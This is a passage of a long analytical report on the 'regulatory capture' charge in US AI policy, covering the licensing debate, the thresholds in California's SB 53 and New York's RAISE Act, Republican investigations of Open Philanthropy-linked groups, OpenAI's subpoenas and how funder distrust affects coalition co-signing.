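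Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, whose work the foundation had funded in 2020, also advocated it. Bordelon reported in early 2024 that the Center for AI Policy wanted permits for "high-risk" systems, liability for severe harms, and a regulator that could pause AI projects in an emergency.

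Raji objected that only some companies would be able to get a licence. An applicant would need lawyers, safety staff and test results before it could train a model, and a company like OpenAI could afford these far more easily than a new one. Licensing would therefore entrench "existing monopolies". Venkatasubramanian added that any limit on who may work on risky AI would give today's leaders an advantage.

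Levine replied that the rules would apply only to frontier models, the most advanced ones. Levine said they would create "unique hurdles and costs" for companies that already had vast resources, and give an advantage to start-ups and independent researchers, who build less dangerous systems and could be left alone. Politico wrote that many AI experts disputed this.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different small companies in mind. Levine's example is a start-up that never builds a frontier model, and a well-drafted rule would exempt such a company. Raji's concern makes most sense for a company that wants to catch up with OpenAI. That company would eventually have to train a frontier model, and would then need the same licence as OpenAI despite having far less money.

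*Once You See the Big Tech Bias*, an angry essay in The Technoskeptic, a magazine critical of the technology industry, rejected the whole charge. It pointed out that critics had offered no evidence of capture, and that the requirements in President Biden's executive order would not apply until models were about five times larger than GPT-4. It also called it absurd to accuse people who lobby for regulation of secretly wanting to avoid it. The charge is less absurd than the essay suggests, because companies sometimes favour a costly rule if it costs their competitors more.

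### What the same cost does to small and large developers

Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $5 million a year in staff, testing and paperwork. The three developers below are invented, and each has revenue equal to its budget to keep the sums simple. In the last column, the rule applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

| Developer | Annual budget | Cost with no threshold | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
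|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $20 million | 25% of budget | Nothing |
| Challenger | $1 billion | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Leading company | $20 billion | 0.025% | 0.025% |

Without a threshold, complying with the rule would take a share of the start-up's budget a thousand times larger than the leading company's, and could easily put the start-up out of business. This is the simplest form of Raji's argument, and it is correct for any fixed cost that everyone has to pay.

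The threshold removes all of the start-up's compliance costs, as Levine said it would. This gives the start-up little advantage over the leading company, which spends only 0.025% of its budget on compliance. The challenger still spends 0.5%, 20 times the leading company's share, but that is unlikely to decide whether it survives.

With a licence, the largest cost might instead be the wait. If the challenger had to pause for six months while a regulator considered its application, it could spend $500 million on salaries and idle computers with no new model to sell, a hundred times the compliance cost in the table. The leading company would lose time too, but it could keep earning money from models that already had licences. Raising the threshold would not fix this, because the challenger would have to apply just as it was becoming a serious competitor.

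Whether Raji or Levine is right depends on the rule. Fixed paperwork costs do little harm to competition if the law exempts small developers, but a slow or unpredictable licensing process could do a lot of harm even with the same exemption.

### The thresholds California and New York chose

Congress never passed a licensing law, but two states have written rules for frontier developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December, on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law, which they did in 2026.

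| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Who has the full duties | Developers of such models with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | The same |
| Time to report a serious safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
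| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Both laws mainly require the developers they cover to publish and follow a plan for preventing catastrophic harm. Neither requires developers to get permission to train or release a model, so the laws provide only limited evidence about Raji's argument, which concerned licences. They are a fairer test of Levine's claim that lawmakers could regulate frontier AI and leave small companies alone.

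Levine was right on that point. A start-up that uses someone else's model, or trains a modest one, has no duties as a frontier developer under either law. In California, a company with less than $500 million in revenue that trains a model above the computing threshold has some lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about the model, but does not face the fines.

The computing threshold alone excludes most companies. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and might average 40 percent of that in a long training run. At that rate, reaching the threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost almost $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. The hypothetical $5 million compliance cost would add less than 4 percent to that bill, so the price of computing is a much bigger obstacle to new competitors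 than compliance.

The revenue test helps newcomers even more, because an AI company can raise billions before it earns anything. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product, and it would not have had the full duties under either law. The final RAISE Act favoured new competitors more than the version New York's legislature passed in June 2025. That version applied instead to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, which could have included a company like Safe Superintelligence.

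For people worried about catastrophe, this is a weakness because a well-funded company with no revenue could build a dangerous model under lighter rules than OpenAI's. Developers also keep learning to achieve the same capability with less computing, so a fixed computing threshold will exclude increasingly capable models unless lawmakers update it. SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions for this reason.

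Levine's other claim, that such rules would be a real burden on the leaders, looks much weaker. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At that rate, the company takes in $500 million, the threshold in both laws, in under three days, and enough to pay New York's largest fine in less than half an hour. These laws don't seem to entrench Anthropic or hold it back much.

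### What the companies asked for

The leading AI companies disagreed about licensing in 2023, though they would be expected to support it if it favoured them. In May Altman urged Congress to create an agency that would license the most capable models, which critics saw as a way to protect OpenAI from competitors. In June Jack Clark of Anthropic tweeted that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners", which is close to Raji's argument.

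Clark's position fits poorly with the theory that Open Philanthropy's network was working for Anthropic. Alstott and Matheny were recommending licensing in Washington while Clark, a founder of the company that licensing would supposedly enrich, was arguing against it. Matheny even joined Anthropic's trust that September. A single tweet is weak evidence, and Clark may have expected licensing to fail anyway, but he did publicly argue against what critics took to be the company's interest.

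OpenAI later changed its position. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws, and in May Altman told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies release powerful models would be disastrous for America's lead. OpenAI was still a large company, so if Altman had once seen licensing as protection from competitors, he evidently no longer thought that benefit outweighed the drawbacks. Politics may also explain the change, because the Trump administration was hostile to strict AI rules and OpenAI had good reason to sound agreeable.

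Anthropic moved towards supporting regulation, though not licensing. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, while OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. When Anthropic announced its gift to Public First Action, it said the group's priorities included making companies more open about how they manage risk. The group also opposes any federal override of state laws unless Congress passes stronger safeguards.

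A mild version of the capture argument is most convincing for SB 53. Anthropic already published a safety policy, so the law mostly required it to continue, while rivals with weaker practices had to do more. That can give Anthropic a small advantage. But because of the revenue threshold, the rivals affected are companies such as Google, Meta and OpenAI, not the smaller companies Raji was worried about.

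OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it, and both asked for a national law. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was personally one of the main donors to Leading the Future, a political group that had picked the act's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target. Anthropic's employees had donated $401,250 to the campaigns of Bores and three other politicians by March 2026, according to Transformer. People with fortunes in two leading AI companies were thus funding opposite sides of the same election, which is hard to explain if everyone in the industry expected safety rules to make the leading companies richer.

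The next proposals may be harder to judge. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who read Anthropic's filing closely, concluded that the company will not slow down on its own, and he thinks most measures to pace AI development have to cover the whole industry. If a pacing rule held back only the most advanced developers, others could catch up. If it limited how fast every developer could improve, it would keep the companies in their present order, with Anthropic near the top.

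## How Republicans took up the charge

Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian criticised Open Philanthropy's network because they wanted Congress to put tougher rules on AI already in use. Less than nine months later, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, attacked President Biden's AI policy and cited the Politico article that had quoted them. Cruz shared their suspicion about who was paying for advice, but he wanted far fewer rules.

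### The House Science Committee and the grant to RAND

Three Republican and three Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee had made an earlier complaint in a letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on 14 December 2023. Biden's executive order had given NIST a new AI Safety Institute, which was going to pay outside researchers.

NIST officials had told the committee's staff on 2 November that they planned to fund two outside groups, according to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, a Politico report from that December. The staff saw no sign of a competition or a public notice. NIST then did not mention the plan at a public listening session or a briefing for congressional staff. The six members did not name the groups, but an AI researcher and a policy professional at a large technology company told Politico that one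 was RAND.

The members also doubted the quality of the research. They wrote that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and that researchers in the field disagreed about basic definitions, according to the Office of Rep. Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). In a footnote, they cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review. Venkatasubramanian had raised a similar question in October, when he asked what claims about extinction were based on.

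The members asked for a briefing and for open awards. NIST told Politico that it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions. It would not say whether its staff had mentioned RAND to the committee, and RAND did not answer questions about a partnership.

In February 2024 three of the letter's six signers, Zoe Lofgren, Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte, joined a request for more money for the institute (Office of Rep. Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). The letter was therefore not an attempt to stop the institute. Four senators had already asked for $10 million (Nextgov, *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research*, 2024), and three of them, Todd Young, Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, had hosted Horizon fellows. House members who had just criticised the field wanted the same thing, which weakens any suspicion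 that the fellows' influence explains the senators' request. The House Science Committee also had a Horizon fellow in autumn 2023, and its leaders still questioned a grant to another organisation that Open Philanthropy funded.

### What Cruz asked for

Cruz was the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024 and became its chairman in 2025. His inquiries went well beyond RAND.

| Date | Recipient | Request |
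|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Federal Trade Commission, Commerce Department, National Science Foundation (NSF), Transportation Department | Documents and answers about new and borrowed staff working on AI |
| September 2024 | RAND | Its part in the executive order, the staff involved, staff with pay from other organisations, and federal money for work on AI or misinformation |
| November 2024 | Justice Department | An investigation of foreign groups, especially the Centre for the Governance of AI |
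| 2025 | Future of Privacy Forum | How it had used federal grants |

In his July letters, Cruz questioned how agencies had staffed their AI work. Biden had ordered more than 100 actions on AI, and by April 2024 the White House said agencies had finished all those due by then, with only 150 new AI hires. Cruz suspected that agencies had borrowed the rest of the staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which can leave an outside body paying the salary. But he conceded in the NSF letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) that agencies could also have paused other projects or given existing employees more work. His questions covered those possibilities, so full answers would have fairly tested his theory.

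He also had a good point about transparency. Agencies do not have to report these assignments to the Office of Personnel Management. Axios' *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff* notes that the Government Accountability Office had warned in 2022 that nobody knew how often the government used the programme. Most of these assignments probably don't involve AI fellows, though. According to Cruz's letter, NSF alone wanted funding to help support 1,630 such positions, about 20 times the number of fellows Horizon had placed anywhere by January 2026.

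Cruz gave the agencies until 15 July and RAND until 27 September to reply. He doesn't appear to have published any replies or findings. Axios wrote that a Republican victory in the Senate that November could start a long investigation. Republicans won, but by the time Cruz became chairman the Biden officials were leaving, and President Trump soon rescinded the order they had been carrying out.

### From a foundation's grant to "large AI technology companies"

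Cruz gave two main examples in the NSF letter. One was Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive whose money had helped pay for White House science staff. The other was Dustin Moskovitz, whose fellows, according to a New York Post report, were working on AI at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department. Cruz concluded from these examples that "large AI technology companies" were shaping policy "from the inside" to suit an "anti-competitive agenda".

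For the Moskovitz example to support that conclusion, Cruz would have had to show four more things:

1. Moskovitz was acting for an AI company when he funded the fellows.
2. The fellows worked on the policies in question.
3. They changed those policies in the direction the company wanted.
4. The result protected the company from competitors.

Cruz offered almost no evidence of a company link beyond the phrase "Facebook billionaire". Moskovitz had left Facebook many years earlier to run Asana, and by 2024 Facebook's parent company, Meta, was campaigning against strict AI safety rules while Moskovitz was funding their supporters. His investment in Anthropic would have been far better evidence of a company interest, but Cruz did not mention it in the NSF letter, even though the Politico article he cited had described it at length.

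Cruz also did not identify anything a fellow had written or changed. To support his claim that fellows were shaping federal policy for their funders' benefit, he cited Politico's October 2023 article. The critics in that article were mainly worried about Congress and talked about what might happen. In a footnote, Cruz named two Biden officials, Paul Christiano and Tantum Collins, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Former employers can influence an official, but Cruz did not claim that any outside body was paying either man.

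Cruz repeated warnings that the order would keep new companies out of the market. Raji made the same argument about licensing, but it is weaker against the order, because the order required companies to report on their models and did not make them wait for permission.

The Senate Commerce Committee's announcement of the July letters, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, went further than the letters. Its headline presented Big Tech's payment of the salaries as fact. The closest example was Schmidt, who no longer ran Google.

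Cruz tried to supply the missing link to AI companies in his September letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, which is also on the Senate Commerce Committee's website. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. The known funding went from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI. Cruz also described Matheny as a member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, citing a September 2023 announcement, but Matheny had left the trust in December 2023.

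The letter's other personal link between RAND and OpenAI is also odd. Tasha McCauley, a RAND researcher, sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, when she voted to dismiss Sam Altman. She later warned publicly against letting AI companies govern themselves. That record makes her an unlikely person for RAND to have used to advance OpenAI's interests.

### How Cruz used the AI-ethics critics

In the NSF letter, Cruz called algorithmic discrimination "an alarmist phrase" that officials used to justify policing and potentially censoring AI. The phrase refers to automated decisions that treat people unfairly because of race, sex or another protected trait, one of the harms Raji wanted Congress to address.

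Venkatasubramanian is an even stranger ally for the letter. He had compared Open Philanthropy's network to Schmidt's in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, calling it "the same playbook", and Cruz named the same two donors together. But Venkatasubramanian had also co-written the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, and Cruz was attacking the agenda of the White House science office that published it.

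In the RAND letter, Cruz made similar use of *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023), an essay by Brian Chen, the policy director of the research institute Data & Society. Chen argued that the government's new enthusiasm for "safe AI" could reduce the whole debate to technical standards and reporting requirements, and he feared that surveillance and the weakness of workers would then go unchallenged. Cruz also disliked the standards and reporting requirements, but he objected to them as too much government intervention, while Chen thought they might fall far short of what was needed.

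Cruz cited the essay only in a footnote, as a source for Vice President Harris's description of AI risk, and did not claim that Chen agreed with him. The citation still shows how easily people with opposite aims could use the same criticism of "AI safety".

Most of the RAND letter is about free speech. Cruz described the order's safety section as a plan to control what Americans could see and share. He pointed to two Department of Homeland Security contracts, from 2021 and 2022, under which RAND studied misinformation. He also cited a RAND paper suggesting that the government consider basic content-moderation requirements for AI. These are reasonable grounds for asking RAND about its misinformation work, but they have little to do with Open Philanthropy, because taxpayers funded the two contracts.

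### The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Future of Privacy Forum

In November 2024 Cruz changed his legal argument and asked the Justice Department to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people to disclose political work they do in the United States for a foreign principal. The Centre was then co-hosting a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute. Cruz cited the Centre's comments to federal agencies, its appearance at a Senate AI Insight Forum and its staff's meetings with policymakers, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*.

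This accusation is more precise than the one in July, since Cruz named an organisation, a law and the acts that might have broken it. But the law applies to agents, meaning people who act at a foreign principal's request, under its control or with its money. Cruz called the Centre a principal but said it should register. Its American branch or staff might count as its agents, but he did not make that argument. The Centre's collaboration with a British government institute does not show that Britain was directing it. The Justice Department does not appear to have taken any public action.

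The Centre focuses mainly on the governance of advanced AI, so it belongs with the safety groups. Cruz portrayed it as left-wing because it listed unemployment and inequality, both present harms, among the risks of AI.

In 2025, Cruz also accused the Future of Privacy Forum, which works on privacy and discrimination, of promoting Biden's AI "safety" agenda, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*. The forum had received grants from NSF and the Department of Energy. Cruz also accused it of shaping a Texas bill that would have made developers liable for algorithmic discrimination. He noticed that the forum had retitled an old press release about the grants, removing the reference to Biden's order after Trump rescinded it.

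That change deserved an explanation, as did the question of whether federal grants had paid for lobbying in the states. But the forum had applied for public money and announced it in a press release, so the original complaint about a hidden private donor did not fit. Shortly before Cruz wrote to it, the forum had stopped supporting a network of state lawmakers working on AI bills, saying it wanted to avoid "misperceptions" about its mission. Cruz wondered whether Trump's order had prompted the decision.

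### The charge in the Trump administration

The White House took up the argument about regulatory capture in October 2025. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for state AI laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Anthropic replied that it had supported exempting smaller companies, as California's SB 53 largely does.

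Officials attacked effective altruism by name in September 2026, just after several AI leaders, including Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, called for slower development. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Trump called the idea of an AI takeover "a hoax" and that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Sacks, by then a former AI czar, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of linked organisations. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric".

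*How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes these attacks as a way to discredit wider worry about AI before it led to legislation. The movement is a convenient target for a Republican administration, since 70 percent of its members in a 2024 survey leaned left. The attacks do not seem to have reassured the public. In a recent Politico poll, 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, though the poll came too soon after the September campaign to show what effect the campaign had.

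Right-leaning news outlets began reporting on the funding again at the same time. *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) connected Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, to what critics called a coordinated campaign. Two days later, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) said that Anthropic's allies were backing groups that warned about AI. In October, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" by political committees, charities and research groups to win public support for a mandatory slowdown.

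Coordination is plausible, since many of these groups share donors, friends and conferences, but people may also say similar things simply because they agree. The charge had also changed since 2023. Raji feared rules that would protect the leading companies, while Sacks and the Pentagon feared that the movement would hold back the whole American industry, including those companies. Each fear could be right about a different policy, but a slowdown would be a poor way to enrich Anthropic because it would hold Anthropic back too.

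House Republicans meanwhile revived the foreign-agent argument against different targets. In July 2026 six of them wrote to the Justice Department, asking it to investigate foreign money behind opposition to data centres and AI (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). They relied partly on Bitcoin Policy Institute reports about groups with ties to Neville Roy Singham, a businessman living in China. In September two committee chairmen, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, urged the tax authorities to examine nonprofits that opposed data centres (Nomani and Mizell, 2026, *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*).

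The July letter did not mention Open Philanthropy, and it partly conflicted with the conservative case against Horizon. The six members were suspicious of messages opposing export controls on chips, whereas the Washington Examiner had treated a Horizon fellow's work in support of such controls as a sign of the movement's influence. Nathaniel Moran, one of the six, was worried about outside money but was still recruiting an AI fellow for his own office three months later.

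### Industry money in elections

Leading the Future, the political group that OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped fund, had raised $125 million when Ryan Cooper wrote about it in The American Prospect before New York's 2026 primary. Its other donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. It had spent $3.6 million opposing Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, and almost $1 million supporting Representative Ritchie Torres.

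Leading the Future says it supports a national framework for AI, but Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress, a progressive nonprofit that tracks the group's spending, said it opposed every specific proposal for one. McGlynn is an opponent of the group, but the sums alone make it hard to present AI policy funding as a problem on only one side. Leading the Future had raised more than four times the $30.1 million that tax filings show going to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. The money pays for different things, since a political group can campaign openly against a candidate, while a fellow works inside an office that is supposed to be impartial about the fellow's funder.

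The funding networks on the two opposing sides may also overlap. The Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund is one of Horizon's donors. If it belongs to the same Lonsdale, one family has funded both the fellowship and a campaign against the kind of law that safety groups support.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025, OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its plan to give its commercial business more freedom from the nonprofit that controlled it. Its lawyers sent subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to several nonprofits that had criticised the plan, to find out who funded them and whether Musk was behind them.

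That October, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, said a sheriff's deputy had served him at home with a subpoena from OpenAI. He said the company also wanted his private messages about SB 53, which Encode had supported, and he denied that Musk was involved with the group. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that it was fair to question Encode's funding and motives because the group had filed a brief on Musk's side of the case.

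Kwon's reply justifies some of the questions. A company that a rival is suing can reasonably ask whether the rival has paid for a supporting brief. It is harder to see why OpenAI needed a lobbyist's messages about a state safety law, unless it thought Musk had also directed the campaign for the law. A small nonprofit has to spend time and pay legal fees to answer a broad subpoena, even if it has nothing to hide. Cruz's letters to RAND and the agencies could not compel a reply, because he was then in the minority.

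OpenAI also subpoenaed organizations other than the safety groups, including Ekō, which campaigns against corporate abuses, and the San Francisco Foundation, a local charity. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, which had not received a subpoena, told NBC News that OpenAI meant to intimidate its critics.

### The Tarbell journalism fellowships

The NBC News story on the subpoenas became part of the funding dispute because a fellow of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism wrote it. The centre pays reporters' salaries while they work at newsrooms such as Bloomberg, Time and The Guardian. Open Philanthropy is its largest donor. The Future of Life Institute, one of the groups OpenAI had subpoenaed, has given the centre between $100,000 and $1 million. NBC disclosed that connection in the story.

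Tarbell's media fellowship is very similar to Horizon's arrangement, and the Washington Examiner made a similar complaint about it in November 2025, eight days after the newspaper's article about Horizon's fellows. *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed work by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. Tarbell had grown from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. NBC had taken one on about a month before it made large layoffs, so outside money could evidently add a reporter on a subject a newsroom might not otherwise have paid for.

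Cillian Crosson, who runs Tarbell, said the centre kept "strict editorial independence" from its donors and that host newsrooms had complete control. Tarbell says it chooses fellows for their journalism and understanding of AI, not for their views.

The newspaper's evidence does not show much bias. Reporters on an AI fellowship will naturally write about AI safety and regulation, and the review did not compare them with other AI reporters. Many of the stories it listed were about chatbots and eating disorders, deepfakes, bigotry in AI models or the energy that data centres use. Raji and Venkatasubramanian wanted more attention to harms like these. Open Philanthropy was therefore paying for a good deal of reporting on the subjects it was accused of crowding out, even if it was also trying to buy coverage of extinction.

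By naming the donor behind the intermediary, NBC gave its readers the kind of disclosure that David Skaggs had wanted from congressional offices.

### Whether attacks on both camps gave them a reason to cooperate

Cruz made little distinction between people who worried about extinction and people who worried about discrimination. He treated "safety" as a cover for censorship in either case and investigated organisations from both camps. OpenAI also subpoenaed both kinds of group. Safety groups and AI-ethics critics therefore shared an interest in resisting demands for their private messages and in defending a nonprofit's right to lobby without losing its funding or tax status. Weissman's defence of other groups shows that some people outside the safety camp recognised this shared interest.

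By September 2026 the incentive was weaker, because Trump officials were attacking effective altruism by name. A civil rights group could avoid those attacks by keeping its distance from anyone with Open Philanthropy money. Many on the left also still disliked the movement for their own reasons, and the officials' attacks had not changed their minds. Only a month after the Pentagon's post, Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, called it a justification for "antisocial oligarchy".

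Safety groups could also look for allies on the right. In July 2026, Public First Action, the nonprofit Anthropic had helped fund, announced a $15 million project to win Republican support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Arguments about racial bias would probably not help that project, so an attack from the right could push a safety group away from AI-ethics critics as easily as towards them.

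Demand Progress worked alongside the safety camp without joining it. Cooper reports that the group chose to track Leading the Future rather than Jobs and Democracy PAC, the rival committee associated with Anthropic, because its resources were limited and Anthropic seemed "somewhat less evil". Demand Progress did not have to trust Anthropic to decide that Leading the Future was the more important opponent.

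Some of the pressure may soon ease. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027 and gain the power to issue subpoenas, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). They have promised inquiries into Nvidia, data centres and the White House's ties to industry, among other subjects. Cruz will lose his chairmanship, but the Justice Department and the tax authorities will still be part of Trump's administration.

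## How distrust of a funder can affect a decision to co-sign

Demand Progress could track Leading the Future's spending without putting its name beside anyone else's. Co-signing, or publicly joining other organisations on a letter, a statement or a list of a bill's supporters, is riskier. A group can read the text before signing, but it often can't find out who else has seen the draft, why a partner wants its signature, or how the partner will use the resulting attention. Trust between organisations here means a group's willingness to co-sign with a partner whose aims it cannot fully check.

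### Three ways funding can reduce trust

A group may suspect that its partner has hidden aims. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian said Open Philanthropy's influence was "all kind of hidden", and feared that Congress could adopt the network's policies without knowing about the conflicts of interest behind them. Experiments on "astroturfing", in which a sponsor sets up a group that pretends to be a grassroots movement, suggest that people react strongly to concealment. Participants who read Lock and Seele's descriptions of astroturf and genuine grassroots lobbying found the astroturf group barely trustworthy, and trusted it even less if they thought the practice was common.

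Funding can also damage a group's reputation by association. A civil rights organisation might believe that its partner is honest and still worry about what reporters, friendly lawmakers or its own members will think. *Poisoning the Well* describes two survey experiments in which participants learned that a local advocacy group was a front for a corporation or a think tank. They then trusted advocacy groups in general less, including groups that had done nothing wrong.

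These experiments apply only loosely to Open Philanthropy, which published its grants, and to Horizon, which never claimed to be a grassroots movement. They also measured the opinions of individuals, whereas an organisation deciding whether to sign has lawyers, past dealings with the partner and more time to ask questions.

The third problem is fear of strengthening a richer rival, which can arise even when a partner is open and respectable. If a joint letter succeeds, the partner with more staff can visit more offices afterwards and steer the bill towards its own priorities. Deborah Raji said the civil rights alliance was outgunned by a network that was "so organized" and "so homogenous in their ideology". The rival could also be a company, since critics thought licensing would help OpenAI and Anthropic.

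### How to tell distrust from disagreement

A group can refuse to sign because it dislikes the policy. An organisation that opposes licensing would turn down a licensing letter even from its closest ally. Raji likewise objected mostly to the evidence in a study in which Open Philanthropy-funded researchers suggested that language models could help people make bioweapons. She said that anyone could find the same information with Google, and that objection would be just as good or bad if someone else had paid for the study.

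The four explanations predict different behaviour.

| Reason for refusing | What might change the group's mind | Evidence that would point to this reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion of hidden aims | Full disclosure of donors, drafts and company ties | The group asks who is paying, and signs once it gets an answer |
| Damage to reputation | A way to help without appearing beside the partner | The group supports the same measure privately or in its own letter |
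| Fear of a richer rival | Equal control over the text and the follow-up | The group signs when it leads the campaign and refuses when the partner does |
| Disagreement about policy | A different text | The group refuses the same text from a partner it trusts |

The clearest test would be to offer a group the same text twice, from sponsors with different funders. That rarely happens in politics, so the next best evidence would be emails or interviews in which people explained a refusal at the time. Public lists of signatures are much weaker evidence, because a missing name may mean that nobody invited the group, that its board met too late, or that it never signs anything. The Center for a New American Security, for instance, told Politico that it "does not take institutional positions on policy issues", so its absence from a letter does not show whether it trusts the funder.

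General differences in outlook are also a poor explanation for some refusals. A Public Welfare Foundation (2025) review of research on coalitions found that people look for partners who share their beliefs and offer them better terms. But according to the review, loose affiliations may need less agreement than coalitions whose members work closely together. Co-signing a single letter is a very loose affiliation. If a group agrees with every line and still refuses to sign, distrust becomes a more likely reason, though the group could also lack time.

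### What people outside the safety camp experienced

Jeff Alstott's email of 19 April 2023 shows how an attempt to find allies can look suspicious. He sent a detailed plan for a federal licensing law to members of the Omidyar Network, who did not belong to the safety camp. He stressed that the plan was "not a RAND report" and did not want his own name attached to it in public, so neither he nor his employer would publicly claim it. Open Philanthropy made one of its large grants to RAND that same month.

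A less suspicious reader would accept RAND's explanation that the plan was unfinished, since researchers often share early drafts. Alstott was also trusting the recipients, any of whom could have embarrassed him. Politico learned of the email anyway but did not say how. It also did not report whether anyone at the Omidyar Network liked the plan, so the email doesn't show that Alstott lost a supporter because of secrecy.

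It is also unclear whether distrust led civil society groups to hold their own Capitol Hill briefing that September. Politico presented the briefing as part of a slow effort to build a counterweight to Open Philanthropy's network, and Raji's complaint about being outgunned suggests fear of a richer rival. But groups that wanted senators to hear about civil rights had good reason to hold their own event even if they fully trusted the safety groups. Nobody Politico quoted described turning down a joint briefing.

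In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, Roel Dobbe, who studies systems safety at Delft University of Technology, gave much clearer evidence of a reputational problem. Dobbe first met effective altruists about ten years earlier as a student at Berkeley, and thought tech billionaires' money had helped their ideas spread there. He pointed to Open Philanthropy's grants to the university's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which were $5.5 million in 2016 and another $11 million later. He no longer wanted to call his work "AI safety", because "it's a tainted word now", and preferred "systems safety".

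Dobbe kept working on safety and gave up only the label, as one would expect from someone avoiding an association. But he is one researcher in the Netherlands, and he was talking about how he describes himself, not about signing a letter. He may also have disliked the ideas as much as the money.

A civil rights group that depends on members of the Congressional Black Caucus could lose more from signing a joint letter than its AI safety partner would. Politico noted that Senator Cory Booker, Representative Valerie Foushee and Vice President Kamala Harris, who all resisted the focus on extinction, are Black, unlike most lawmakers sympathetic to it. Booker told Politico that the technology world "is not an area that often selects for diversity of America". Safiya Noble, who studies technology and race at the University of California, Los Angeles, said it was no surprise that the caucus would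 lead on present harms.

### Researchers who feared losing grants

Several critics in the same article would not give their names. One biosecurity researcher wanted to avoid "blowback" from funders linked to effective altruism, and a researcher who worked on both AI and biosecurity was afraid of losing funding. Two biosecurity researchers feared retaliation from groups that funded their organisations.

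None of them described an actual case of retaliation. Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy said there was "genuine and important expert disagreement" about AI risk and that the foundation did not want to hide it. But rejected researchers seldom learn the full reason, so it is hard for them to discover that the fear is unfounded.

Unlike the other kinds of distrust, this fear could make people sign a letter despite their doubts, or at least keep quiet about them. Readers may then discount the signatures. Ten organisations with the same main donor can look like one, even if all ten sincerely support the letter.

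Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, said openly that superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had repeatedly pressed researchers to concentrate on "global catastrophic biological risks", even if they had to ignore other topics, to win more grants from Open Philanthropy. The center replied that its work on large-scale biological threats "long predated" the foundation's first grant in 2016 and was not directed towards existential threats. The timing is a good answer to the idea that the money created the center's interest. The denial about existential threats largely misses Connell's point, because a catastrophe can be far smaller than extinction. Connell was not a neutral observer, having called effective altruism a "cult".

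### How a donor changed the NAACP's agenda

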